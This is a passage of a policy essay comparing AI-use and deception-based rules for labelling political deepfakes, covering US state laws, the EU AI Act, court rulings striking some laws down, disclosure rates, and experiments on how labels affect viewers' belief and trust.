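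California has passed a law close to each type of rule. AB 2355 is an AI-use rule that requires political committees to label their ads "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to *Political Media*, WashU Law's guide to state laws. AB 2839 was closer to a deception rule. It covered digital election material that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record of what it showed.

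### Four images under each rule

Suppose a campaign publishes an AI-made cartoon of the mayor as a pirate, a photograph edited with ordinary software to put the mayor beside a gangster, a deepfake of the mayor admitting to a bribe, and footage of its own candidate serving lunch at a food bank that closed to the public for the visit.

| Image | AI-use rule | Deception rule | Rule requiring both AI and deception |
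|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made cartoon | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Composite made by hand | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Deepfake | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Staged event | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under the AI-use rule, the campaign has to label the picture of a pirate whom nobody would mistake for the mayor, but it can publish the gangster picture without a label. The gangster picture would need a label if the campaign's editor had made the same image by typing a description into an AI image generator.

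Both rules apply to the deepfake, but they ask different things of the notice. A faint line of text satisfies an AI-use rule unless the law also sets a minimum size. Under a deception rule, the question is whether viewers still believe that the mayor confessed. (The Tydings composite of 1950, with its caption "composite picture", would have raised the same question.)

Neither an AI rule nor a deception rule applies to the food bank visit, because the candidate really served lunch there. A deception rule would apply to staged footage falsely presented as a record of real events, such as the 1934 newsreels against Upton Sinclair if any of the interviewees were actors. Neither rule would have stopped Ken Paxton's campaign from quoting James Talarico's "welcome mat" remark without his mention of a lock.

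Most American states with rules on AI in campaign ads combine the two triggers. FiftyPlusOne reports that they usually require a label only on ads showing a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. This exempts the cartoon, but also the composite.

### The law in the United States and Europe

No federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political ads. By October 2026, according to Solender, four states prohibited certain political deepfakes and 27 more required some form of disclosure, for a total of 31, up from 28 in March. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the lawyer Matthew Shapanka sees no consensus among these laws. They differ on when they apply, whom they bind and whether the image has to harm somebody.

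Many AI election laws apply only near an election, typically for the last 60 to 120 days. Texas bans deepfakes meant to harm a candidate or influence an election for only the 30 days beforehand. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $4,000 fine, according to the Montana Legislature's *AI Elections Penalties*. In 2026 the 30-day window opened in early October. By 22 June, the AI ads that Citizens for Sanity ran against Talarico had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that much of the damage would be done before the law applied.

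A window makes sense against a fake that appears too late for anybody to answer. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, from a consumer group that campaigns for deepfake laws, emphasises this danger. Martin's worry may also be overstated. The effects of ordinary campaign messages fade quickly, so an ad from June has probably lost most of its effect by November, but nobody has tested whether the effects of deepfakes fade as fast.

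Reuters reported that many state laws bind only campaigns, not the social media users who spread their material. The laws also tend to cover only elections. Hawaii's law applied only to material that identified a candidate or a ballot question, so it would not have covered the White House's altered photograph of the protester Nekima Levy Armstrong.

Some states' AI rules cover only attacks. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a Montana law that requires disclaimers on negative ads with AI content. California's disclosure requirement may not have applied to the AI videos that Spencer Pratt shared to promote himself, unless he intended to harm a rival or deceive voters. A law that covers only attacks also misses flattering fakes, such as a crowd enlarged with AI.

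The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them and requires generators to mark their output in machine-readable form. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that the Act exempts certain standard edits from marking and adapts its disclosure requirements for evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. They apply year-round, not only before elections, but don't cover composites made without AI.

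### Free-speech rulings

American judges have been skeptical of the laws closest to a deception rule. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The plaintiffs were satirists, including Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice.

AB 2839 restricted speech according to its subject and its truth, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. Under that test, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but he found the law far too broad because it covered material that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and let anyone who received the material sue. People whose reputations suffer can already sue under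 defamation, privacy and copyright law.

He also objected that the law punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. A deception rule that covered both kinds would avoid that objection.

Satire was a harder problem. California argued that its law did not restrict parody, because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. Mendez replied that ordinary people had taken the plaintiffs' parodies for real. Satirists could protect themselves only by adding a notice, which would have filled the screen in many videos. He concluded that compulsory labels "would kill the joke". Any deception rule will have this problem, because a good parody fools some of the people who see it.

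Hawaii's Act 191, which lost in court in January 2026, was also close to a deception rule, since it covered advertisements made with AI or any other "digital technology" if a reasonable viewer would believe them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the posts planned by one plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, included an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green, and another of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* reports that the judge agreed the state had a compelling interest but found the law too broad. Fraud and defamation typically require actual harm, whereas Act 191 required only a risk of it, according to an extract from the ruling published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

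In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state. Judge Susan Watters then barred officials from enforcing the state's AI campaign ad law against the committee and Dan Bartel, who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Her order protects only those two, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*).

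Minnesota's ban is stricter than most because it applies even to labeled deepfakes. When it first reached an appeals court, it stayed in effect for a reason unrelated to free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judges refused to suspend it because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask. X Corp., which owns the social network X, has filed a separate challenge, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state wants a judge to dismiss it.

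The California and Hawaii rulings leave room for some rules against deception. Mendez suggested that California could ban demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered harm. Such a law could cover the fake Biden robocall of 2024 whether its maker had used AI or an impersonator. It would not cover most of the ads against Talarico, because they lie about a candidate and not about voting. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies unless they fall into a recognised category such as fraud, so a ban on all false claims about candidates' records would probably fail.

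An AI-use rule is not clearly safer in court. Judge Mendez wrote that a pure transparency requirement also faces strict scrutiny if it forces people to add words to non-commercial speech. But he was considering satirists. AB 2355 binds political committees, which already put notices on their ads, so a judge may be more willing to accept one more.

### How often sponsors disclose

In September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project found that 69% of the AI ads it had identified had no AI disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78% of the spending, so average spending on an undisclosed ad was about 1.6 times that on a disclosed one. True disclosure rates are probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

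Many of these sponsors broke no law. Georgia does not require disclosure, so the ads about Jon Ossoff's beauty treatments did not need a label. In states that require labels only in the 60 days before an election, the requirement took effect on 4 September, the day the project published its figures. The figures therefore measure what sponsors do when few rules apply to them, and are little help in estimating how many comply when a rule does apply.

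Professional norms don't seem to fill the gap. In a survey of political consultants described by FiftyPlusOne, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. Even so, most of the ads on Wesleyan's list didn't disclose their use of AI. These findings can't be directly converted into a rate of hypocrisy, since many of the listed ads contain only a little AI.

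Platforms also miss many AI images. LeeYouk cites an audit in which researchers uploaded material with standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads and commonly removed the signals. They labeled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's high-risk subject areas.

### What labels do to belief

Labels can describe how an image was made or warn that it may mislead. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, whose work LeeYouk reviews, found that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while labels that warned of possible harm did more to discourage sharing.

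Labels can disclose the use of AI or the deception itself, matching the two kinds of rule. California's AB 2355 notice discloses only the use of AI. Hawaii's law called for a notice that the image showed "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur", which is what viewers need to know. Such a notice beside Abdul El-Sayed's invented family photograph would have told viewers more than the ad's vague "in whole or in part".

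Labels that disclose how a video was made also lower trust in truthful material. FiftyPlusOne reports that in an experiment by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, AI disclaimers increased distrust of both real and fake videos. Viewers in the experiment also paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but were less receptive to the videos' message. This is a poor result for a tool meant to help voters tell real footage from fake, because a label has to reduce belief in false videos more than belief in true ones, and a general drop in trust does not show that it does.

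Labelling some images can also make claims illustrated with unlabelled ones more convincing. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They apparently took the label as a judgement on the claim, though it only described the image. A law that requires labels only on AI-generated images could therefore help a campaign that fakes a photo by hand, for example by pasting its opponent beside a gangster.

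A label may not undo a deepfake's influence even if viewers notice and believe it. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes at Purdue University, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters. In the Austrian experiment with Ursula von der Leyen, viewers rated the deepfake least credible and still moved towards its message, but this is only indirect support because the experiment used no label. A direct test would show the same deepfake with and without a clear notice, then ask viewers what they think happened and what they think of the politician. If the notice corrected their beliefs about what happened but not their opinion of the politician, the deepfake would no longer deceive them about the record but would still work as an attack.

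In an April presentation, Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators that research had not clearly shown that labels work, that the effects were small, and that wording mattered. Vermont's law took effect in March 2026.

### The case for AI-specific rules

Supporters of AI-use rules say such rules are easy to define. A sponsor knows whether it used a generator, and no official has to decide what a reasonable viewer would think. This is an advantage, since Mendez also found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague.

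But even when a sponsor can easily know whether an ad used AI, it can be hard for anyone else to prove. The Wesleyan researchers say that for many ads they cannot be sure whether the makers used AI. The White House's picture of Levy Armstrong can be proved false, but it is only probably AI-made. The phrase "substantially altered" in California's notice also requires a judgement about how much AI is too much.

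Another argument for targeting AI is that it has removed the expense that used to limit fakes. "Before AI, these sorts of falsehoods would require a full movie studio," Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen told Tuquero. He is right about lifelike video of a candidate, and a law that targets newly cheap fakes is not arbitrary. But his point supports a rule about deepfakes, not a notice on every AI-generated handshake. It also does not apply to composites like the gangster picture, which Photoshop had already made cheap.

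The best argument for labelling AI video is that voters could then trust unlabelled clips, and a politician could not easily dismiss a real recording as AI. This would be valuable if AI does create a new kind of doubt, but it works only if nearly everybody complies. Suppose that 20 of every 100 realistic political clips are AI-generated and nobody labels a real one. If sponsors label 30% of the AI clips, 14 of the 94 unlabelled clips are AI-generated, or 15%, so a voter learns very little from a missing label. If sponsors label 90%, the share falls to 2 in 82, about 2%, and a missing label becomes good evidence that a clip is real. Sponsors who mean to deceive are the least likely to comply, so a high rate would take serious enforcement.

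### The case against AI-specific rules

Rules on AI use penalise people who deceive nobody. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The Californian candidate who cloned his own voice when he had laryngitis would lose trust in the same way if he had to disclose it. One of LeeYouk's participants, who makes finance posts for Instagram, used AI to stretch magazine pictures to fit a layout and never mentioned it, for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated.

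A defender of labels can answer that viewers are entitled to the information and that better wording would reduce the stigma. There is some evidence that wording helps. In a study by Li and Lu, people reacted better to generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. But the images still lowered trust compared with photographs. This loss of trust also gives sponsors a reason to hide harmless uses of AI, which makes the labels less informative.

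The other objection is that these rules don't cover fakes made with older methods. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result suggests that AI labels make those fakes more believable, in which case leaving them out of the law does some harm. A legislature can reply that it may deal with the newest problem first and that the victim of a vicious composite can sue for defamation, which would be a good answer if the labels had no effect on older fakes.

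A better rule would target deception and require only a notice. The notice would tell viewers that the event did not happen, and it would appear on any paid political ad that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, whether the portrayal is hostile or flattering and whatever tools the sponsor used. The gangster composite and the bribe deepfake would need the notice, but the pirate and the food bank would not. Limiting the rule to paid ads would leave most satirists alone, but it would also miss unpaid posts like the White House's.

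Such a rule would still require officials to judge what looks realistic, and a judge is most likely to find a disclaimer burdensome if it is large enough for viewers to notice. Hawaii required lettering at least as large as the largest other text in the video, shown for the video's whole length. A label as faint as the Republican Senate committee's "AI GENERATED" would not be burdensome, but viewers could miss it.
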